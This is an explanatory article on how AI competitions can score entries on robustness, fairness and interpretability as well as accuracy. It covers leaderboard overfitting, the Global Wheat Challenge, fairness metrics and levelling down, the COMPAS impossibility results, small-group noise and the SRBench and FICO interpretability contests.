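# Scoring AI competitions on robustness, interpretability and fairness as well as accuracy

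## Why do AI competitions rank entries by one number, and what does it miss?

In an AI competition, many teams build models for the same task, such as spotting a disease, forecasting a shop's sales or translating a text. Most competitions rank entries (the models or sets of predictions that teams submit) by a single measure of how well they do the task. Some organisers also want models that are robust (they keep working when conditions change), fair (they treat groups of people alike) or interpretable (a person can make sense of their outputs). To reward these qualities, an organiser has to measure them and then either combine the measurements into one score or publish them side by side.

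Kaggle, founded in 2010, is the most widely used platform for such contests. The organiser publishes a training set of examples with the right answers (labels) attached, and a test set without its labels. Teams train their models on the training set, predict the labels of the test set and upload their predictions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) explains that Kaggle splits the test set at random into a public and a private part and does not tell the teams which example belongs to which. A program scores every upload on both parts. The public score appears immediately on the leaderboard, a ranked table that all the teams can see during the contest. The private score stays hidden until the deadline, and it alone determines the winner.

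In this format the organiser often receives only a list of labels, which doesn't show how the model would behave on other inputs or why it gave its answers. Some organisers therefore ask for the code and run it on their own servers, which costs more but lets them measure other properties too.

### What one number is good for

*Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024), a guide for organisers, advises them to choose one primary question and express it in one objective metric. Organisers can then use a single number to pick the winner without a jury. A program can compute it, so a contest can handle many submissions (the busiest accuracy contest that Roelofs and colleagues examined drew 35,247). It also gives teams a clear target. ARC Prize (2025), a contest built on a set of reasoning puzzles, set the goal at 85% accuracy on private tasks, within a limit on computing.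 Some contests have no such metric, including one that asked for rule changes to make punts in American football safer. But Escalante and colleagues report that these open-ended contests draw far fewer participants and that organisers have to score every submission by hand.

Rankings by one number have also served research well. Moritz Hardt's article *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that models tend to rank in the same order on different datasets, even when their accuracy figures differ. Popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. When researchers retrained the main models of the ImageNet years on ImageNot, a noisy dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, the models ranked in the same order. These comparisons measure only task performance, so they don't show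 whether the most accurate model is also the fairest.

A ranking can also make winners look clearly better than losers when they aren't. *How to judge a competition* (Pavão, 2023) describes a contest on detecting wheat in photographs in which third and fourth place differed by 0.0001, but only the top three shared the $15,000 prize.

### The usual measures of performance

The performance score is the part of the overall score that measures how well an entry does the task itself, and there are several ways to compute it. Suppose a model estimates each of ten patients' probability of having a disease, and two of them turn out to have it.

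| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Predicted probability | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Call at threshold 0.5 | sick | healthy | sick | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |

Someone has to choose a decision threshold, here 0.5, to turn probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. The probabilities for patients 1 and 3 exceed it. The model is right about eight patients out of ten, so its accuracy is 0.8. The base rate, the share of patients who have the disease, is 0.2, so an entry that predicts everyone is healthy also gets 0.8. Such an entry is degenerate, meaning that it scores well but is useless for the task.

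The true positive rate is the share of sick patients the model flags, here one of two, or 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, here one of eight, or 0.125. Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, which Escalante and colleagues list as a common mistake in contest design. Sending a sick patient home may do more harm than asking a healthy one to take another test. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sick patients classified correctly (0.5) and the share of healthy patients classified correctly (0.875). The model scores 0.69, and the entry that calls everybody healthy drops to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

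All of these figures move with the threshold. Lower it to 0.35 and the model catches patient 2 without any new false alarm, so accuracy rises to 0.9 and balanced accuracy to 0.94, though the model has not changed at all. Two other measures avoid the threshold by working on the probabilities:

- **AUC**, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one (a tie counts as half). The table holds 16 such pairs. The model orders 15 of them correctly and fails on patients 2 and 3, so its AUC is 0.94.
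- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. The model scores 0.094; giving every patient the base rate of 0.2 would score 0.16.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving all ten probabilities leaves it at 0.94 but worsens the Brier score to about 0.11. An organiser who cares whether events given a 40% probability happen about 40% of the time should therefore not rank by AUC alone. Pavão observes that the order of entries is usually very sensitive to the choice of metric, so which entry wins depends partly on the metric the organiser chooses, even when only performance counts.

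### What an accurate model can still get wrong

Robustness is how well performance holds up when the inputs differ from the training data, by accident or by design. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes a failure in M5 Forecasting, a Kaggle contest on predicting Walmart's daily sales. Many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen in June in earlier years. The trend broke in June 2016, and those entries ranked poorly on the private leaderboard. The contest exposed the weakness only because its private data came from a later period. A random split of the same weeks would probably have hidden it.

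The fairness gap is the difference between groups of people in a chosen performance or error measure. Suppose patient 1 in the table is a man and patient 2 is a woman. At the 0.5 threshold, the model then finds the only sick man and misses the only sick woman, but its accuracy is still 0.8. With only two sick patients this could be luck, which is why fairness is hard to measure on small groups. Larger tests have found the same kind of problem in leading language systems. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) cites work in which models did better on inputs that fitted gender stereotypes.

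Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a model produces a given output. Santy and Bhattacharya (2021), in *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards*, discuss machine translation used in court or between the police and a member of the public. People relying on these translations need some account of where they came from, and the system should decline to translate when its confidence is low. The usual quality metric counts strings of words that the machine's translation shares with a human one, so a model can rank first without providing that account or declining when it should.

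### Two ways for a measure to go bad

These omissions matter more because a contest is designed to make teams compete for leaderboard rank. Goodhart's law describes the risk, and Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, gives its standard wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a competition, this can happen because teams overfit the test data or exploit the scoring formula. People often treat these as one problem, but the two need different remedies.

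A team overfits the test data when it tunes its entry to chance patterns in that data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how little skill this takes. A team can upload many lists of random yes-or-no guesses. Each is right about half the time, but by luck some do slightly better on the public examples. The team keeps those lists and takes their majority vote on each example, which combines their small advantages into a larger one. With k uploads and n public examples, the apparent gain over guessing grows in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many uploads double it. In the paper's simulation, with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 others, the final entry scored far better than chance on the public leaderboard but no better than chance on the other examples.

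Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals. It works like this for each team:

1. Compute the error of the new entry on the public test data.
2. Compare it with the team's best displayed error so far.
3. If the new error is lower by more than a fixed margin, display it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise display the old best again.

If the best error is 0.20 and the margin is 0.01, an entry with an error of 0.195 doesn't change the displayed score, so the team cannot tell whether it did slightly better or much worse. An entry with an error of 0.183 changes the display to 0.18. Lucky fluctuations mostly fall inside the margin, so the team learns nothing from them. An error between 0 and 1 can drop by 0.01 only about a hundred times, which limits how much information the leaderboard can reveal, however often the team submits.

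Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the gap between the displayed best error and the true best error is with high probability at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of uploads and n is the number of test examples. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, the bound grows very slowly with extra uploads. It also shrinks slowly with extra data. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes eight times as many test examples. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 with a randomised version, so that halving the bound takes a little under six times as many. For practical use, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own margin from the statistical noise in the comparison. When they ran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through it, the ranking hardly changed.

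That last result may mean that ordinary contestants rarely overfit much, and larger-scale evidence supports this. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign of overfitting. When top entries did overfit, the effect on classification accuracy was typically less than 1%. Most of the exceptions had unusual data splits or very small test sets. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people. Medical contests may face the same problem because patients are scarce. Bönisch and Losaria report a larger average gap between public and private scores, 5–10%, but their figure combines overfitting with changes in the data like the one in M5.

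Neither the Ladder nor a private leaderboard stops an entry from exploiting the scoring formula. The entry that calls everybody healthy has an accuracy of 0.8, which is not due to luck with the test set. It would score 0.8 again on a million new patients with the same base rate. The Ladder guarantees that a displayed score is close to the score the entry would get on unlimited fresh data, and here the two are already equal. More data, fresher data and fewer uploads would not remove the entry's advantage. Only a different formula, such as balanced accuracy, would do that. Every criterion that an organiser adds to a score has its own formula, which entrants can exploit in the same way.

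### The leaderboard's idea of value and the user's

An entry that earned its score honestly may still be the wrong one for the person who wants to use it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain this using utility, the economist's word for the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They treat the leaderboard as if it were a consumer too, so that they can compare what raises a model's value on the leaderboard with what raises its value to a user.

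A gain in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it lifts an entry past a rival, though any gain is of some use to a user. In one example, a simple word-sequence model has 78% accuracy, a small neural network 81% and a large one 92%. A light model at 85% would suit many people with modest hardware, but it would not take first place, so few teams build it. The ranking also leaves out the cost of running a model. GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, held records on several tasks in 2020, while most researchers could neither reproduce it nor get access to it. A model that becomes more robust or fairer does not move up the ranking unless its score on the test data also rises.

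Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that their argument about incentives has limits. People do build efficient models without any reward from a leaderboard. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitates and keeps 97% of its language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also don't measure how often users end up with the wrong model, but their central point, that no single ranking can suit users who want different things, doesn't depend on that measurement. They would have leaderboards publish each entry's cost, speed and worst-group performance, and let every user set the weights and re-rank.

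An organiser who wants to count more than accuracy can merge the criteria into a single composite score or report them separately. Both take extra work. Santy and Bhattacharya note that a model's size is easy to read off, but measuring bias, robustness or interpretability takes special datasets and procedures. Escalante and colleagues generally advise against merging, because teams may then optimise one criterion at the expense of the others, or end up mediocre on all of them. They accept it when there are genuinely several objectives and the organiser weighs them carefully. Otherwise they suggest separate tracks, as in M5, which had one for forecasts and another for estimates of their uncertainty.

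Separate tracks do not help, however, when the organiser wants one model with both qualities. For example, a deepfake-detection contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, called for both a high AUC and fairness that carries over to real-world cases. A composite score can be used to pick a winner, but the organiser must first decide how much accuracy to give up for a gain in fairness. Reporting the scores in separate columns leaves that decision to the reader, but if there is a prize, the organiser still has to choose a winner.

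## How are robustness and fairness turned into numbers?

Accuracy is an average over the whole test set. To measure robustness or fairness, an organiser has to split that average by the quality of the input, where it came from or the group a person belongs to, and then combine the resulting scores into one number. In one wheat-detection contest, a different method of combining them would have changed the winner.

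### Damaged, hostile and unfamiliar inputs

In the simplest robustness test, the organiser adds blur, noise or fog to the same test images at, say, five increasing levels, runs the model at each level and averages the five accuracies. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on clean images, then 0.88, 0.84, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.43 at the five levels. Its average over those levels is 0.70. A model that scores 0.70 at every level gets the same average, though it is much better on the most damaged images and much worse on the least damaged. Some scores instead use the drop from clean accuracy to this average, here 0.20. This measure is flawed because an entry that gives every image the same label shows no drop.

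A harsher test lets an attacker change each input by a small amount, such as a few levels of brightness per pixel, in search of a change that makes the model err. The score is the share of inputs that the model gets right whatever the attacker does:

accuracy under attack = (1/n) × Σ min over |δ| ≤ ε of [1 if the model is right on xᵢ + δ, otherwise 0]

Here xᵢ is one of the n test inputs, δ is the change and ε is the largest change the rules allow. An example counts as wrong if even one allowed change succeeds. No program can try every change, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound, and a stronger attack can only lower it. An entry may therefore look robust only because the organiser's attack program works badly on that type of model.

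Neither test measures how well a model will work in a hospital or field that was not in its training data. To measure that, organisers hold back all the data from some places and score the entries on it.

### The Global Wheat Challenge

The Global Wheat Challenge 2020, a Kaggle contest, tested whether models were robust to a change of region. Its organisers wanted a model that could find wheat heads in field photographs from anywhere in the world, because the number of heads per square metre largely determines the yield. Teams trained their models on images from Europe and North America, and the organisers scored the models on images from Asia and Australia.

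For each image, the scoring program divided the number of heads found by the number found, missed or wrongly reported. It then averaged over all test images. David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021), in *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, explain why that was a mistake. The test images came from four collections, or domains, and one Japanese domain supplied 994 of the 1,276 images. That gave it 78% of the weight, so a team could rank high by doing well there and poorly elsewhere. The alternative they propose averages within each domain first:

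domain-weighted accuracy = (1/D) × Σ over domains of (average accuracy in that domain)

With four domains, each gets 25% of the weight. David and colleagues re-scored a sample of the entries this way. The runner-up would have won, the ninth-placed entry would have come second and the winner third. The third-placed entry, which had shared in the prize money, would have dropped below 100th. The sampled entries had scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on the contest's metric, but their domain-weighted accuracies varied more widely, from 0.3 to 0.6.

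The weights probably don't explain all of this reshuffling. David and colleagues had also corrected labelling errors, simplified the metric and rewritten its code, and when scores are this close, small changes like these also affect the ranking. Equal weighting could also let a few odd photographs decide the contest, because the smallest domain had only 20 images and each would count as much as 50 images from the largest.

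More domains would help with both problems. The runner-up, the best of the re-scored entries, beat an older reference model on only 16 of 27 further domains. David and colleagues suspect that teams had tuned their models to the four test domains, and they recommend using at least 10 to 15 domains with contrasting conditions.

*Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021) redefined a domain as the images taken at one site, in one session, with one camera. The training images came from 18 European domains and the final test images from 18 domains on other continents. The 2020 organisers had drawn the public and private test images at random from the same domains. In 2021 the two sets had no domain in common, so teams could no longer tune an entry on the fields that would decide the ranking.

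The 2021 winner was more robust than the best 2020 entry. When David, Ogidi and colleagues (2023) retrained the 2020 entry on the 2021 data in *Global Wheat Head Detection Challenges*, the new winner still beat it in nearly every domain. The improved scoring may explain only part of this gain. The 2021 winner used YOLOv5, a detection model that the 2020 rules had excluded over its licence, and David and colleagues say luck may have played a role. The winner's accuracy averaged 0.70 but was as low as 0.2 in some domains. Averaging over domains stops a large one from dominating the score, but a model can still win despite failing badly in some of them.

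### Summarising performance across groups

Fairness measures start from a similar table, with groups of people in place of fields. The organiser chooses a base measure, such as the true positive rate (the detection rate, in a medical contest), and computes it for each of K groups. Call the results r₁ to r_K, and their average r̄. These are common ways to condense them:

- **Largest-minus-smallest gap:** max(r) − min(r). Lower is better, and zero means no measured difference.
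- **Average minus standard deviation:** r̄ − √(Σ(r_k − r̄)²/K). Higher is better.
- **Worst-group performance:** min(r). Higher is better.
- **Equalized odds:** the larger of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. Lower is better.

The same metric name can refer to different formulas. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) defines equalized odds as above, as the larger of the two gaps, while *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) adds the gaps together. An entry with gaps of 0.10 and 0.08 scores 0.10 by the first formula and 0.18 by the second, so contest rules should include the formula as well as the name.

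The choice of base measure also determines which kind of fairness is scored. A gap in true positive rates measures what Pavão lists as equal opportunity, while a gap in the share of people the model flags, rightly or wrongly, measures demographic parity. An entry can reach perfect demographic parity by flagging the right people in one group and random people in the other, as long as it flags the same share of each.

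### Levelling down

A model can close a gap between groups by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off one. Philosophers and lawyers call the second method levelling down. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another. The table compares it with a model that detects 80% in both groups and with one that detects more cases in both but has a wider gap. In each model, the false positive rate is the same for both groups.

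| Measure | Rates 0.90 and 0.80 | Rates 0.80 and 0.80 | Rates 0.96 and 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-minus-smallest gap (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Equalized odds (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average minus standard deviation (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Worst-group performance (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The gap and equalized odds give the levelled-down model a perfect score and put the model that is better for everybody in last place. Worst-group performance neither rewards nor penalises levelling down, so an organiser who wants to penalise it also has to score overall performance.

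Average minus standard deviation looks just as safe in the table only because there are two groups. With a third group at a rate of 0.80, lowering the best group from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the score from 0.786 to 0.80. In general, making a group slightly worse raises the score whenever that group is more than one standard deviation above the average. Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K when computing the standard deviation, and then levelling down raises the score even with two groups (from 0.78 to 0.80).

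Levelling down is common in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain it with an imaginary lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Its developers can relabel some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains once the false alarms become unacceptable, the only way to close it is to relabel some white patients from high risk to low risk, which makes the system miss more of their cancers without helping any Black patients.

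Standard methods for equalising groups try to lose as little accuracy as possible. Relabelling the least certain cases loses the least accuracy, and both groups have such cases, so these methods raise one group's rate and lower the other's. A contest that scores accuracy together with the gap between groups gives its entrants the same incentive. Mittelstadt and colleagues would keep gaps as a warning sign and instead require a minimum rate for every group.

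Zietlow and colleagues trained image recognition models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates between groups. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap shrank, but accuracy fell even for the worse-off group. They attribute this to the size of the networks. A large network labels its training images almost perfectly, so the training data has hardly any gap for the penalty to correct. The gap appears only on new images, and one way to shrink it is to make the whole model less accurate, since random guessing would remove it completely.

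Tomar reports a similar result on American census data, with tasks such as predicting income. One method set a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise the odds. This lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell less, by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. When the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, its accuracy stayed within one point of the unadjusted model's in only 1.7% of cases. A contest's minimum accuracy requirement would have excluded nearly all the others.

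The problem also occurs outside research benchmarks. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. The system improved its compliance metric but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement set no minimum for total views.

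All this favours worst-group measures over gaps. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) adds a theoretical argument, using a model of a decision-maker who accepts or rejects applicants. In the model, putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but putting more weight on the gap can lower the better-off group's. Zietlow and colleagues recommend using accuracy as the worst-group measure, because an entry can maximise the worst group's true positive rate by calling everybody positive.

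### Why a contest must choose one definition of fairness

An organiser usually cannot demand fairness in every sense at once, because the different senses conflict mathematically. This conflict was at the centre of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

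Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that they follow from an identity which holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, and FPR is its false positive rate. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of positive cases that the model misses. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are positive.

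Suppose the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5.

| | Base rate 0.3 | Base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 300 | 500 |
| Cases the model finds (70%) | 210 | 350 |
| False alarms, if 70% of flags are right | 90 | 150 |
| Negative cases | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 0.13 | 0.30 |

No change to the model's design can alter the last row. If flags are equally reliable in both groups and the model misses the same share of cases in each, a healthy person in the second group is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. In the data that Chouldechova used, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any tool whose ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

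Making two groups' false positive rates equal shifts the difference to other error measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case where the base rate is 50% in the first group and 30% in the second. Lowering the second group's decision threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's, and its false negative rate is then 26.6%. By Chouldechova's identity, only about 54% of the people flagged in the second group are true positives at that threshold.

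A similar conflict exists for models that output probabilities. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who get a score of 0.4, 40% are positive, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** positive people get the same average score in both groups.
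- **Balance for the negative class:** negative people get the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let y be the average score of positive people and x that of negative people, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p·y + (1−p)·x = p, or p(1−y) = (1−p)x. Two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a model nearly meets the conditions, its predictions must be nearly perfect or the groups' base rates must be nearly equal.

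An organiser could remove the conflict by selecting test cases so that every group has the same base rate, but the PPVs would apply to a population that doesn't exist. It seems better to choose a fairness definition based on the harm that errors would cause. In cancer screening, a missed case does the most damage, which is a reason to compare false negative rates. When a flag leads to punishment, there is a stronger case for comparing false positive rates. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for hiring or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

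### Small groups create gaps by chance

Whichever definition the organiser chooses, the measured gap is usually larger than the true one. If a model's true detection rate is 0.7 in each of five groups, the true gap is zero. But if each group has only 20 positive cases, each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10, and the largest of the five rates exceeds the smallest by about 2.3 standard errors on average, which is a gap of about 0.24. Worst-group performance is also underestimated, since the lowest of the five rates will be around 0.58 on average. If dozens of equally fair entries compete on such a test set, their fairness ranking is mostly luck.

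Larger groups are the most reliable remedy, but they require much more data. The expected gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group size, so 80 positive cases per group would still produce a gap of about 0.12, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 450. Organisers often want to examine combinations such as older Black women, and each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Tomar leaves out groups with fewer than 25 people, which reduces the noise, but Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, object that dropping small groups can marginalise them further.

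Lum and colleagues tested six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the largest and smallest values, and found that all of them exaggerate those differences. The exaggeration grew as they divided 5,000 simulated people into more groups. A model can therefore appear less fair across languages than across age bands only because there are more languages.

For one summary, the variance across groups, they give an exact correction. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the group rates. Subtracting an estimate of that second part removes the bias:

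corrected variance = measured variance − (1/K) × Σ (standard error of group k)²

A negative result is set to zero. In the example with five groups, the measured variance would average about 0.0105, all of it noise, and the correction removes nearly all of that. The largest-minus-smallest gap has no equally simple correction, which is a reason to prefer the variance when groups are small.

An organiser may also want an interval around the estimate, but the usual method, the bootstrap, fails here. It draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies between them. Each redraw adds a second layer of sampling noise, so correcting for one layer is not enough. In a simulation with 100 equally well-served groups, the 95% intervals from the singly corrected variance never contained the true value. When Lum and colleagues corrected for both layers,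 more than 99% of the intervals contained it. They also applied the double correction to a model that predicts income from the Adult dataset of 1994 census records. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero.

Later work tries to produce intervals that hold for many groups at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) points out that a single margin wide enough for the smallest group would be useless for the others, so it scales the calculation by group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for very small groups and offers a test that adapts to group size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns such intervals into a score that a contest could use. It keeps only the part of each group's gap that sampling noise cannot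 plausibly explain, then averages those parts over the groups.

Such a score no longer penalises an entry for bad luck, but it can miss real unfairness. A detection rate measured on 20 cases from one group has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.2, so even if the group's true rate were 0.2 below everyone else's, the score would show no gap about half the time. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also builds fairness metrics from hypothesis tests, and in its experiments these metrics encouraged developers to gather more data. In a contest, the organiser has to gather it, because entrants cannot add people to the test set.

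## Can interpretability be scored?

A program can compute worst-group accuracy from an entry's predictions and the right answers. Interpretability is harder to score because it depends on the reader as well as the model. An epidemiologist may follow a formula that means nothing to a patient, and a bank's data scientist and a loan applicant want different explanations of the same refusal. Rudin (2018) argues in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because what makes a model interpretable differs from field to field.

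Contests therefore score something easier to measure and hope that interpretability goes with it. There are four main stand-ins:

- **Simplicity:** the model is small, such as a formula with few terms.
- **Faithfulness:** an explanation describes what the model actually did to reach its output.
- **Plausibility:** experts in the field find the model or its explanation believable.
- **Usefulness:** people make better decisions with the model or explanation than without it.

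An entry can do well on one of these and badly on another. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race, a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions with the rule that Black people will be arrested. That rule is simple, but it is wrong about how the first model works. Plausibility can also conflict with faithfulness. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. A radiologist would find the true explanation absurd and might well believe an invented one about the lungs.

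### A contest for readable formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Its main attraction is that a person can read the result. SRBench, a benchmark for symbolic regression software, held a contest in 2022 that scored both simplicity and an expert's trust. The organisers ran the teams' software on datasets the teams had not seen. De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023) analysed the results in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*.

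Thirteen teams entered and one withdrew. The rest had to pass a gate, which is a minimum score on one criterion that an entry must reach before the organisers rank it on the others. Each program ran ten times on 20 public datasets and had to beat plain linear regression on median R². R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Two programs failed, one of them because it returned linear models. Another arrived too late for the later stages, which left nine.

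For the synthetic track, the organisers generated data from formulas they knew. The tasks were to rediscover the exact formula, ignore irrelevant variables, avoid noisy shortcuts, predict outside the range of the training data and cope with noise. According to SRBench's rules, the scoring worked like this on each dataset:

1. Measure accuracy as R², rounded to three decimals.
2. Measure simplicity as −log₅(s), rounded to one decimal, where s is the number of components in the formula after algebra software has simplified it.
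3. Measure success at the task, such as the share of irrelevant variables that the formula leaves out.
4. Take each program's median over ten runs on each measure, and rank the programs so that the best gets the highest number.
5. Take the harmonic mean of each program's three ranks.

The final score averages step 5 over the datasets. Because of the logarithm and the rounding, a formula with 4 components beats one with 5, but formulas with 85 and 90 components tie. The harmonic mean of three ranks a, b and c is 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), and a single bad rank lowers it sharply. A program with two ranks of 8 and a bad rank of 1 gets 2.4, although its ordinary average is 5.7. A program with three ranks of 5 gets 5. The organisers chose the harmonic mean so that software could not rank high by returning very simple formulas that fit badly.

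QLattice, from the company Abzu AI, won this track and was among the top three on every criterion, but the differences among the top five programs were not statistically significant.

The task with irrelevant variables shows that a formula can get a good combined score without identifying the right variables. The true formula used ten of the 20 variables. A program called PySR got the best combined score at all three levels of difficulty with 7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇, which anyone with school algebra can read. But x₂ and x₆ did not affect the outcome, and the formula misses seven of the ten variables that did. A scientist who trusted it because it was short would have been wrong about which variables matter.

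### What the expert added

In the real-world track, the programs had to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. Nobody knew the true formula, so Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease expert and one of the organisers, rated how much she trusted each model from 1 to 5. Her screen showed the formula, plots of its predictions, its R², its simplicity score and the name of the program.

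Under the rules, the model that the expert ranked first should have won, but the organisers instead used the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust. They must have used ranks here too, since the winning score was 5.75 and none of the raw measurements can exceed 5. Majumder could see the accuracy and simplicity scores when she gave her ratings, so both may have counted twice. The organisers also showed her the most accurate of each program's ten formulas, although the rules specified the one with median accuracy. This change favours programs whose results vary a lot from run to run.

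The winner was uDSR, from a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. De Franca and colleagues describe its model as a simple, plausible linear formula with one interaction between variables. SRBench published these scores:

| Program | Synthetic track | Real-world track |
|---|---|---|
| QLattice | 6.23 (1st) | 5.21 (2nd) |
| PySR | 5.26 (2nd) | 4.17 (6th) |
| uDSR | 4.67 (3rd) | 5.75 (1st) |
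| Operon | 4.38 (4th) | 4.80 (4th) |
| Bingo | 4.32 (5th) | 4.66 (5th) |
| E2ET | 2.74 (6th) | 2.72 (8th) |
| GeneticEngine | 2.54 (7th) | 4.99 (3rd) |
| EQL | 1.33 (8th) | no score |
| PS-Tree | 0.85 (9th) | 3.15 (7th) |

For the eight programs with both scores, the rank correlation between the tracks is 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. With so few programs, chance could easily produce a correlation that high. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the expert agreed with the simplicity formula, because the tracks used different data and her rating was only a third of the real-world score. The published tables give the combined scores but not her ratings, so it is unclear whether she trusted the shorter formulas more.

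A shorter formula isn't necessarily easier to understand. De Franca and colleagues point out that a chain of functions such as sin(exp(cos x)) has four components, while sin x + exp x × cos x has eight. The chain gets the better simplicity score, though most people would find the longer formula easier to reason about. An expert can notice this, but expert ratings have their own drawbacks. *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the analysis, calls them "snapshot" evaluations because other researchers can't reproduce them as they can a computed score. The expert also has to decide what she considers interpretable before rating anything, and comparing every pair of models would take far more work. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning the benchmark into a living one that keeps up with new methods. The same expert would then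 have to keep rating new models by the same standard.

### The loan contest where one team left out the black box

The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge of 2018 came closer to testing whether explanations are useful. insideARM reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran it with Google and academics from several universities. FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 variables. Teams had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. They also had to explain the model as a whole and its individual predictions. For several variables, the estimated risk could move in only one direction, so that a better payment record could never count against an applicant.

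According to FICO's announcement of the winners, the explanations were judged on how useful they were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and on how long that person took to go through them. Hiding the prediction was sensible because readers who already know it may find almost any reason for it convincing. A team from IBM won.

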